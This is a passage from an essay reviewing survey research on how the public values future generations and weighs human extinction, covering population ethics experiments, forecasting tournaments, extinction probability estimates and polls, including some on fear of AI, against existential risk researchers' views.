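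The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research, makes a similar objection to the utopia version. In notes based on a quick reading of the study, it compares the wording to "leading the witness", since the text presents the future in a way that emphasises how much extinction would destroy. It grants that the result shows people are not extremely resistant to the argument. It also doubts that quick answers from Prolific users represent the British or American public, and mentions that the study's funders included the Centre for Effective Altruism. (It decided not to commission a full evaluation.)

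The objection is fair if one takes the utopia figures as the public's real opinion. Nobody can promise a future without war or sadness, and the American respondents in the first study expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The utopia version also states that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the control version does not mention, so some people may have been responding to that loss rather than to the happiness of future people.

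However, the utopia version has an advantage over the control as a test for a value gap, because it tells every reader the most important facts, that the survivors recover and that the future is long and happy. The control leaves these open, so one reader may imagine a million good years after recovery, while another imagines a ruined world or a few more centuries much like this one. Such beliefs do seem to matter, since people in the first study who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51).

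With those facts fixed, the gap between the existential risk group and the public shrinks from 62 to 18 percentage points in Britain, and from 67 to 28 in the United States. Because one of the groups had only 37 people, the remaining gap in Britain could be as small as about 5 points. Much of the disagreement in the control version may therefore come from different beliefs about what would happen after a catastrophe, or from some respondents not thinking about it at all.

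But the utopia version probably makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is. The existential risk group was already so close to 100 per cent that its share could hardly rise. Also, someone who values a perfect future at 5 billion lives and someone who values it at 10¹⁶ would both have chosen the second difference. Two groups could therefore agree almost completely in this version and still disagree by a factor of a million about how much to sacrifice for the future.

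A mixture of the two readings fits the evidence best. Inattention to the future explains some of the public's answers, since a short reminder changed many of them. It is unlikely to explain them all, because between a quarter and a third of the public still chose the first difference when they were told that humanity would recover and have a perfect future. For most of these people, the deaths of four fifths of humanity seem to outweigh the loss of everyone who might come later. Those who chose the second difference need not be total utilitarians or accept the rest of the techno-utopian approach. None of the versions included a scenario in which humanity survives but stops inventing things.

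### Evidence since 2019

The first finding, that most people think extinction would be bad, has held up fairly well. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Year | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
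|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China | 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States | 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The share who said "bad" is about ten points lower than in 2019, but people may not have become less worried. The earlier study offered only "bad" and "not bad", so a person with mild doubts might have chosen "bad" then and "neither" here. The similarity between the American and Chinese answers is more interesting, because nearly all the earlier evidence came from two English-speaking countries. But all three samples are small groups of online volunteers, and 59 of the 202 Chinese participants were excluded for failing an attention check.

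Coleman and colleagues also gave the 2022 American sample a list of possible reasons why extinction would be good or bad. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure to uphold a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two go beyond the immediate harm, which supports the idea that the public cares about the long term but often doesn't think of it unprompted. However, the list itself prompted respondents to consider these reasons, and those who rated a reason as strong may not think it outweighs 4.8 billion deaths.

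Most participants also pictured a sudden or gradual disaster that involved great suffering and killed everyone alive. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. This is some evidence against the view that the public, like Finneron-Burns, objects to extinction only because of the suffering it would cause. It is not evidence that the end of humanity matters more to people than the deaths of most people now alive.

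Coleman and colleagues did not ask which of Parfit's two differences is greater, and no other team appears to have published a study repeating that question. The American and student studies of 2019 and some of the supplementary studies were replications, but the same three people ran them. Respondents in these studies also answered before COVID-19 killed millions and before most people had used an AI chatbot. Either experience might have changed how people picture a global catastrophe, so nobody knows whether four in five would still choose the first difference.

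## How the public values future generations and new lives

People could have several reasons for thinking that the deaths of most people now alive would be worse than the loss of humanity's whole future. They may care less about people who live further in the future. They may care about everyone who will ever live, but see no loss if some people never come to exist. Or they may want humanity to continue, but think that billions of deaths matter more. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied these attitudes separately, and the public is much closer to total utilitarianism on some of them than on others.

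### Lives saved now and lives saved later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports three telephone surveys from 1990 and 1991 that asked Americans to choose between two equally expensive government programmes against pollution. In one version, the first programme would save 100 lives now and the second would save 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the numbers or the dates, which let the researchers estimate how many future lives people would accept in place of one present life. The table gives the estimates for the median respondent.

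| Delay | Where respondents lived | Future lives worth one life today | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | United States | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | United States | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | Maryland | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | Washington area | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland | 45 | 3.8% |

Individual answers varied widely. With a delay of 100 years, 47 per cent preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 later. But at each delay in the national and Maryland surveys, about 10 per cent would have saved the future group even if it was smaller.

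The median answers are far from the equal weight that Bostrom assumes. His 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth amount to about 10 million births a year for a billion years. If each life counts 3.8 per cent less for every year of delay, together they count as much as about 260 million people alive today. Cropper and colleagues also tried a formula in which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows, and it fitted the longer delays fairly well. Extending that formula raises the figure to about 3.3 billion, still less than half the present population. Nobody asked the respondents about people a million years from now, so both figures are only illustrations. But they show that someone can give real weight to the next few generations without letting the far future dominate her decisions.

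However, people who chose the earlier programme may have done so because of their beliefs about the future rather than their values. In the Washington survey, 31 per cent of those who always chose it said technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. A strong longtermist could accept either reason. Another 32 per cent said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like a value. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that the people who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question.

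Self-interest may explain some of the answers too. Older respondents discounted future lives more heavily. So did people with children at home when the delay was 25 years or longer, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while the children were young. But 40 per cent of the national sample said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families, and these respondents were not significantly more likely to choose the earlier programme.

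In a later survey of 401 people, results also varied widely with the wording of the question, because some wordings brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind and others suppressed them. For example, a choice between two programmes invites doubts about whether the later one will work, but asking whether a death in 2030 is worse than a death in 2130 does not. Many versions showed no preference for present generations over future ones. The 45-to-1 ratio is therefore good evidence of how people choose between programmes, but poor evidence that they think a person born next century matters 45 times less.

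*The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 5,095 Americans recruited through Prolific weighed saving fewer people today against an explicitly less certain chance of saving more people in a later generation. Participants favoured the present more as the chance of helping future people fell, particularly when those people were further in the future.

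Expected value explains part of this pattern. A 5 per cent chance of saving ten people saves half a person on average, so someone who valued everyone equally would also prefer to save one person for certain. But if the chance stayed the same, that person would not require more lives to be saved just because they were further in the future. The effect of distance in time is therefore better evidence that people value future lives less, although some participants may have doubted the stated chance for distant generations.

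Answers to more direct questions also suggest a preference for the present. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a forum post, analyses two samples from a survey by SoGive and Rethink Priorities, two organisations close to effective altruism. In both samples, it found that more people gave greater importance to putting present people first than to treating future people as equally deserving of help. Older respondents tended to favour the present more, as they had in Cropper and colleagues' surveys.

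The public thus seems to fall short of the equal concern for future people that strong longtermists usually assume, but how far short depends heavily on the question. The surveys were not designed to sample existential risk researchers, so they can establish only the public's side of any gap in values. Bostrom has assumed equal weight in his published work, but his colleagues might answer differently.

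### Total, average and neutral views

The future victims in Cropper and colleagues' question would exist whichever programme the government chose. Extinction is different because it prevents people from existing. Whether this is a loss is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

Suppose ten people live on an island, each at happiness level 8, where 0 is neither good nor bad. Ten more people are then born, and the first ten stay exactly as happy as before. Three views disagree about whether the island has improved:

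- On the total view, the better population is the one with the greater sum of happiness.
- On the average view, it is the one with the higher average.
- On the neutral view, adding happy people makes things neither better nor worse.

Many people who hold the neutral view still think it is bad to create people who will be miserable. Philosophers call this combination the asymmetry, and the last column of the table is based on it.

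| Ten people added | New total | New average | Total view | Average view | Neutral view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8 | – | – | – |
| At level 10 | 180 | 9 | Better | Better | No better or worse |
| At level 4 | 120 | 6 | Better | Worse | No better or worse |
| At level −4 | 40 | 2 | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Each view has implications that many people find hard to accept. On the total view, 81 islanders at level 1 are better than ten at level 8, because their levels add up to 81 rather than 80. In the extreme form of this result, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one of perfectly happy people. On the average view, adding an eleventh person at level −90 to an island of ten people in agony at −100 improves it. On the neutral view, creating a blissfully happy person is not an improvement.

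The views also differ on how bad extinction would be. If future lives would be happy, their absence would be an enormous loss on the total view but not a loss in itself on the neutral view. On the average view, roughly, a longer future is better only if later people are happier than earlier ones.

### Whether adding happy people is good

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested how far Americans agree with these views in nine online experiments. (They give the total number of participants as 5,776, but the numbers they report recruiting for each experiment add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.)

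In two of the experiments, participants imagined adding one person to a world that was either empty or already contained people with exactly neutral lives. The new person would be either extremely happy (level 100) or extremely unhappy (level −100). Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference.

| World before the addition | Average rating, happy person added | Average rating, unhappy person added |
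|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 1 million people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| 10 billion people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought that adding a happy person made the world better, which contradicts the neutral view. They also thought this was about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad, so they did not accept the asymmetry either. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears with similar results. Nearly 75 per cent of his participants thought that a couple deciding whether to have another child should consider both the happiness and the suffering in the child's life. Only 15 per cent thought that suffering alone was relevant.

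People rated adding a happy person most favourably when the world was otherwise empty. Because nobody else was there to enjoy her company, this result counters much of the objection that people who welcome such an addition are thinking of the pleasure she would bring to her parents and friends.

The result supports one premise of Bostrom's argument, but only in a weak form. Caviola and colleagues did not ask how many new happy lives would make up for one death, so someone who rated adding a happy person as an improvement might think it just as important as saving a life, or only a thousandth as important. The experiments also concerned which outcomes are better, not what anyone has a duty to do. As Caviola and colleagues point out, people may think it good to create a happy person without thinking anyone is obliged to.

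### How many people, and how happy

The appeal of adding happy people seems to fade as populations grow. Caviola and colleagues asked another 789 people to compare two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. Half the participants read that everyone was happy, and the rest that everyone was unhappy. They rated their preference on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 a strong preference for the larger civilisation. For happy civilisations, the average was 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people, and 4.33 when it was between 1 million and 10 million. For 1 billion against 10 billion it was 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller civilisation. When participants named an ideal size for a happy civilisation, the median was 1.5 million people.

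On the total view, the larger happy civilisation is better every time. Participants may still have worried about overcrowding, which several mentioned in their comments, although they were told there were several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. If the answers do reflect people's values, those values are far from the hope of filling space with as many happy beings as possible. But they are compatible with wanting a long future. A civilisation of 1.5 million people lasting 10 million years would contain about 150 billion century-long lives.

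The two civilisations in each of these comparisons had the same average happiness, so the average view could not explain a preference for either size. To see how much the average matters, Caviola and colleagues first held total happiness fixed. Participants preferred 4,000 people at level 60 to 6,000 people at level 40, although both total 240,000. They then gave another 461 people choices in which the total and the average conflicted. One civilisation always had 1,000 people at level 100, a total of 100,000. The table shows the average answers for five larger but less happy alternatives, on a scale from 1 (definitely the smaller) to 7 (definitely the larger).

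| Larger civilisation | Total happiness | Told to answer quickly | Told to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at level 90 | 9 million | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at level 70 | 7 million | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at level 50 | 5 million | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at level 50 | 50 million | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at level 50 | 50 billion | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a small drop in average happiness in exchange for many more people, which someone who cared only about the average would never do. But they leaned towards 1,000 extremely happy people over a billion moderately happy ones, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much happiness in total. Few people seem to care only about average happiness or only about total happiness.

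Asking participants to "think long and hard" moved their answers part of the way towards the total view. Defenders of the field's priorities could take this as a sign that the public would come closer to their values if it thought more, but Caviola and colleagues are more cautious. Participants could compare the two averages at a glance but had to multiply to find the totals, so quick answers may have favoured the average because it was easier to see. Problems that made the total easier to see might produce the opposite pattern.

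In their last experiment, Caviola and colleagues found a conflict in people's judgements. Participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level −100 with a population of the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were slightly less miserable. They tended to prefer the larger population, which had a higher average, even though it contained nearly twice as much suffering when the added people were at −90. But when asked in general terms whether it is good for such people to come into existence, participants said it was bad. Researchers who wanted existential risk priorities to reflect the public's values would have to choose between these judgements.

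### How suffering counts against happiness

Bostrom assumes that future lives will usually be good. The less certain this is, the more it matters how people weigh suffering against happiness. Caviola and colleagues described a world of 1,000 people, some of whom felt as if they were falling in love and others as if they were being tortured. They asked participants what share would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not to exist. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

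Torture may be more intense than love, in which case a total utilitarian would also require a large majority of happy people. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran a version with mild feelings that participants accepted as equally intense. The average share of happy people that participants required fell to about 62 per cent. The most common answer was 51 per cent, the smallest whole-number majority, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51. These participants weighed happiness and suffering equally. Most of the others wanted a larger majority of happy people, which raised the average.

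The difference could change how someone ranks existential risks. If 55 per cent of future people were happy and the other 45 per cent were just as unhappy, a total utilitarian would want that future to happen, but someone who required 62 per cent to be happy would not. She might still want to prevent extinction if she expected most lives to be good, but she would have more reason to fear a lasting dystopia. People seem to be even stricter about acting to create a world. In a pilot study with 172 participants, the median respondent would push a button to create a new world only if it had 1,000 generally happy people for every 10 who generally suffered.

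The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, argues in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* that people on average consider it more valuable to prevent a very large unhappy population than to ensure a very large happy one. It infers this from the experiment on civilisations of different sizes, in which the preference for smaller unhappy civilisations grew stronger as the numbers rose, while the preference for larger happy ones faded and then reversed. This is a plausible reading of the averages, but each participant saw only happy civilisations or only unhappy ones, so nobody weighed one against the other.

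### The evaluators' doubts

The Unjournal commissioned two evaluations of the study. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, rated the paper highly but was only weakly confident that people reject the neutral view and the asymmetry. He expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they can choose from. For example, they might accept the asymmetry if it let them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

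Bruers also doubts that participants gave suffering extra weight. Someone who says a world must be 75 per cent happy to be positive overall might also say it must be 75 per cent unhappy to be negative, and that anything in between is neither. That person would be weighing happiness and suffering equally. Caviola and colleagues asked only when a world becomes positive, so they cannot rule this out. They did define a positive world as one whose existence is better than its non-existence, which leaves less room for a middle range, but participants may not have read the definition so precisely.

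The second evaluator, an anonymous experimental economist, had deeper objections, arguing that participants had never chosen between populations before and that the happiness scale forced them to think like utilitarians. Some experiments excluded people who rejected the scale from the analysis, though they may have had good reasons for rejecting it. Many of the rest struggled with the arithmetic. Only 47 per cent recognised that 4,000 people at level 60 and 6,000 at level 40 have the same total happiness. Caviola and colleagues found the same preference for higher average happiness among those who got the sums right, so poor arithmetic does not explain that preference. The errors do suggest, however, that many participants had no settled view about total happiness.

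The evaluator also objects to claims about what "people believe" that are based on an average of different moral positions. In the experiment with equal feelings, for example, the average of 62 per cent describes neither the participants who weighed the two equally nor those who wanted a much larger majority. Reinstein calls the work a strong start and recommends surveys in more countries, with differently worded questions, before drawing confident conclusions about people in general.

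The finding most relevant to the dispute is that participants thought adding a happy person is good. It came from two small American samples, but it faces fewer of these objections than the other findings. The question required no multiplication, and over 98 per cent of participants in the second experiment thought it made sense. Cremer and Kemp may therefore be wrong if they expect most people to find every part of total utilitarianism alien. On the evidence so far, though, the public disagrees with total utilitarianism about the ideal population size and about accepting lower average happiness in exchange for more people. Caviola and colleagues studied only lay people, so their results do not show whether existential risk researchers would answer differently. A researcher who wants to prevent extinction could well share the public's reluctance to exchange 1,000 blissful people for a billion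 moderately happy ones.

### Whether humanity's continuation matters in itself

People might also want humanity to survive for reasons unrelated to how many happy lives the future contains. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on extinction, examines the idea that humanity is something more than its members. On this idea, humanity could remain the same thing even after other people had replaced everyone now alive. Extinction would then destroy something that is left out when we add up individual lives.

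Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, tested whether ordinary people think this way. They asked people to choose between what the researchers describe as a longer, narrower humanity and a shorter, wider one. For example, the longer future might have a population of 1 million for 300,000 years, and the shorter one a population of 1 billion for 300 years. If each person lives for a century, both futures contain 3 billion lives. The researchers also kept the amount of happiness the same.

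People preferred the longer future, even though neither a total utilitarian nor someone who cares only about average happiness would have a reason to prefer either one. Coleman and colleagues infer that people value humanity's continued existence beyond the welfare it contains. They suspect that knowing humanity will continue for a long time gives people a greater sense of meaning in their own lives, and they planned a second study to test this.

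These futures differ in population size as well as duration. Participants in the earlier experiments named 1.5 million as the ideal size for a happy civilisation, and a preference for small populations could by itself lead people to choose 1 million at a time over 1 billion. Some may also have disliked the idea of humanity ending in only 300 years, when their own descendants might be alive. A better test would compare two futures with equally large populations and distant end dates, and adjust happiness so that the totals matched. The result is promising but not yet established, because it comes from the summary of a first study, which gives neither the number of participants nor the strength of the preference.

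Other answers also suggest that people value more than happiness. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone was unhappy, the median answer was 100, although zero would have meant no suffering. They suggest that participants may have wanted humanity to exist even if everyone was unhappy. In the survey of reasons for thinking extinction bad, people strongly endorsed the loss of human progress as a reason, which is not simply a loss of happiness.

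This attitude brings the public closer to existential risk researchers on preventing extinction, but not to total utilitarianism. It is compatible with strong longtermism, which ranks options by their effects on the far future without specifying that only happiness matters. Coleman and colleagues' result does not show how researchers would choose, and some researchers may want humanity to continue for the same reason the public does.

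## How likely the public thinks extinction is and how much priority it gives to prevention

People who want humanity to continue may still see little reason to spend money on its survival if they think extinction is very unlikely. In five studies between 2022 and 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked 2,147 people how likely they thought extinction was, how much governments should do about it, or both. All were online volunteers, and most were American.

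The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. Coleman and colleagues had expected a lower figure in China, but the difference between the countries could be due to chance. About three quarters of participants in each country put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or more. The averages were much higher than the medians, at 15 to 23 per cent, because a minority thought extinction very likely.

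In the 2022 American survey, 92 per cent of participants said that humanity could act to reduce the danger of extinction at least slightly. In 2024, Americans rated governments as most able to reduce it meaningfully, companies as next most able, and ordinary citizens as least able.

### What experts and superforecasters expect

The public's estimates can be compared with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts in relevant fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about events up to two years ahead.

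Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, discussed one another's forecasts, and jointly summarized the best arguments for higher and lower figures. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so for dates after 2030 participants also had to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest predictions earned the reward.

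The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and a later post on AI by Hadshar and the institute. "Extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
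| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who put the risk from AI at about 25 per cent by 2100 and 11 who put it at about 0.1 per cent. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave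 a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparably terrible collapse in that time, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

It is hard to know whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts' 6 per cent may partly reflect who agreed to take part. Roughly half of the experts also dropped out. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 forecasts that had come due by mid-2025, the two groups had done about equally well, and both had been much more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public. Both had underestimated progress in AI, however, so the superforecasters' figure for AI may be too low.

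Newer estimates mostly concern AI. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Those asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median of about 50 per cent on a similar question beforehand, but people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. One person's estimate cannot show whether experts as a group have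 become more pessimistic, and nobody has repeated the tournament's question often enough to find out.

The public's estimate of 5 per cent is close to the experts' 6 per cent and five times the superforecasters' 1 per cent. The match with the experts may be a coincidence, because the public's figure varies widely. One group of Americans in 2023 gave a median of 12 per cent, and answers in the institute's public survey fell about a millionfold when it asked for odds instead of percentages. But there is no sign that people give extinction a low priority because they think it much less likely than experts do.

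### How much priority people give to prevention

Whether the public gives preventing extinction a low priority depends on the question asked. In the 2022 American survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world spent 2 per cent of its income on reducing that risk and should spend 11 per cent.

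Even Ord suggests only 1 per cent of world output as an eventual goal, and his proposals imply that current spending is below 0.01 per cent. But the question didn't ask people what they would give up, and someone who thinks the world already spends 2 per cent may choose 11 per cent simply because it is several times more.

Two years later, Coleman and colleagues asked a different sample of Americans to rank eight issues by their importance for society, and extinction came sixth.

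| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving health care | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transport | 5.86 |
| Reducing car crashes | 6.67 |

Participants disagreed about extinction more than about any other issue. Their rankings of it were more spread out than random placement would produce (a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 2.3), so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom. Its sixth place in the average ranking therefore describes few participants' views well.

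In two experiments in early 2023, Americans said whether they would give limited resources to reducing extinction risk or to a current issue such as health care, education or homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour extinction prevention). The control group in January leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, with an average of 0.54, while the control group in March leaned slightly towards the current issue, with an average of −0.68. In 2019, participants in a study by Schubert and colleagues leaned towards prevention when they compared it with other areas of government. Together, the answers suggest that most people consider preventing extinction a serious priority, but they do not show how it ranks against schools and hospitals.

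Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become the very highest priority. The median American answer in 2022 was 30 per cent, six times the median estimate of the actual risk. The median Chinese answer was 40 per cent. Among the Americans, 71 per cent gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies that they did not yet consider extinction likely enough for its prevention to be the highest priority.

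This is hard to reconcile with the 63 per cent of the same sample who had agreed that preventing extinction should come first. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of the participants contradicted themselves. They may have used the agreement question to say that extinction matters, and taken the threshold question more literally. Either way, it would be unwise to treat 30 per cent as people's considered view.

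### Where the threshold comes from

If the 30 per cent threshold is roughly right, replacing the public's 5 per cent estimate with the experts' 6 per cent would change almost nobody's priorities, because both are far below it. So if existential risk researchers want to put prevention first and the public does not, the main reason must be something other than their estimates of the probability of extinction. Coleman and colleagues write that many experts would give prevention top priority at far lower probabilities, though they cite no survey that asked experts for a threshold.

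A threshold depends on other beliefs as well as values, so the remaining difference may not be one of values alone. Suppose a government can either fund a health programme that will save 24 million lives or spend the same money on preventing extinction. The expected benefit of prevention is the chance of extinction times the share of that risk the money would remove times the number of lives at stake. The threshold is the chance of extinction at which this product equals 24 million.

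| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Share of the risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now living | 8 billion | 1% | 30% |
| Only people now living | 8 billion | 6% | 5% |
| People now living and 40 billion future people | 48 billion | 1% | 5% |

The people in the first two rows have the same values and disagree only about how well the money would work. The person in the last row agrees with the person in the first row about how well it would work, but counts future people. If a survey recorded only the thresholds, researchers could not tell whether someone who answered 5 per cent was more hopeful about prevention or more concerned about the future.

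Coleman and colleagues asked whether action could help, but the answers do not settle this, because someone who thinks humanity could "at least slightly" reduce the risk might mean by a tenth or by a millionth. The researchers acknowledge that people may believe prevention is possible in principle but doubt that anyone knows what to do. They also acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how strongly people favour those already alive, which would be the most direct evidence of a difference in values.

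People also disagree about how many future people there will be. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates, mostly in Britain and the United States. Williams and the institute report that the graduates' median forecasts were extinction in the year 2500 and only 9 billion more births. The experts' medians were the year 6261 and 135 billion births, and the superforecasters' were the year 15,000 and 500 billion.

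If there will be only 9 billion future people, someone who values them as highly as living people would consider extinction only about twice as bad as would someone who counts just the living. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the factor is over a million. People who expect a short future could therefore seem indifferent to future generations even if they value them. The graduates' answers are rough. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion people will be born within 70 years, so the figure makes little sense if humanity lasts until 2500. Some respondents probably guessed a year and a number without connecting them.

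The experts' median is also far below Bostrom's figure, although their average could be much higher if they saw even a small chance of an enormous future. If the 6 per cent risk by 2100 continued at the same rate, extinction would become more likely than not by about 2900. The experts' median date of 6261 therefore suggests that many of them expect the risk to fall, as the time of perils hypothesis holds, though medians from separate questions may not describe any one person's view.

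Research on more familiar dangers supports the idea that people's priorities depend more on values than on probabilities. For *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked 3,000 Americans to compare pairs of risks drawn from a list of 100 that threaten lives. Respondents were good at judging which risks kill more people, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. But these judgements explained relatively little of what they wanted the government to do. Their views on which victims most deserve protection, and on whether a problem is the government's responsibility, explained more.

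If people judge extinction the way Friedman's respondents judged other dangers, telling them it is more likely than they think will not raise its priority much. The comparison has limits, because the respondents could draw on news and experience of dangers that kill people, and nobody has experienced extinction. Extinction would also kill everyone, so ideas about who deserves protection may matter less.

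### Attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues tested the role of the threshold more directly by trying to lower it. In the January 2023 experiment, half of the 1,000 participants first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in the world. The other half answered only the second question.

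When participants thought about the city first, their median threshold for extinction fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, and the share whose threshold was higher than their own estimate of the risk fell from 75 to 63 per cent. But when they chose between preventing extinction and addressing current issues, the average rose only from 0.54 to 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

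Coleman and colleagues infer that people do not set their priorities mainly by comparing the risk with a threshold. This is plausible, but the experiment could have missed a real effect. The treatment moved only about 12 per cent of participants to the other side of their own threshold. Even if each of them had shifted two points towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by about a quarter of a point, which is within the study's margin of error. The treatment may also have changed only the number people wrote down. Someone who had just answered 10 per cent for a city would look inconsistent if they then answered 20 per cent for the whole world.

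In the March experiment, half of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepared. Of this group, 85 per cent answered at least two of three practice problems correctly. The researchers told the group to use the method for the remaining questions.

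The training had no effect on the threshold or on priorities. Its only clear effect was to lower the median estimate of the risk from 12 to 5 per cent, so trained participants were less likely than the others to think extinction probable enough to come first. This is discouraging for defenders of the field who expect the public to adopt their priorities once it understands expected value.

The result is weaker evidence against the claim that people would change their minds after deliberation. Participants learned to multiply, but the lesson did not cover how long humanity might survive, whether future people count, or how much a given programme would reduce the danger. Someone who thinks only the living matter and that prevention rarely works could apply the method correctly and still put health care first. A reminder about humanity's future changed many people's answers to Parfit's question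 about near-extinction and extinction, but nobody in these experiments received that reminder before setting priorities.

### Which dangers people fear

The public and the experts differ more clearly about what might end humanity. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults in July and August 2024 to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. They weighted the responses to represent the adult population. The table compares their results with those of a 2023 YouGov poll, which let people in Britain choose up to three dangers from a list.

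| Danger | Named without prompting, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The percentages in the two columns are not strictly comparable, since nearly everyone in the 2024 survey named three dangers and most people in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen two. That should have made every YouGov figure lower, but the figure for AI was higher. This may be because many people find the danger from AI plausible but don't think of it unprompted, or worry that naming it would sound silly.

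In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. The superforecasters rated extinction from AI about 90 times as likely as extinction from all natural causes together, yet the British respondents were almost three times as likely to name a cosmic event as to name AI. This looks like a belief gap. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the danger from AI differed eightfold. The institute suggests that they also favoured AI because they thought work on it was short of money compared with work on other risks.

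British opinion in 2024 may be a poor guide to opinion now, because fear of AI seems to have grown. In early 2023, a Rethink Priorities poll found that about 66 per cent of Americans thought it "not at all likely" that AI would cause human extinction. More recent American polls have had very different results.

| Poll | Date | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 | 53% think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity |
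| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, including 17% who think it almost certain |
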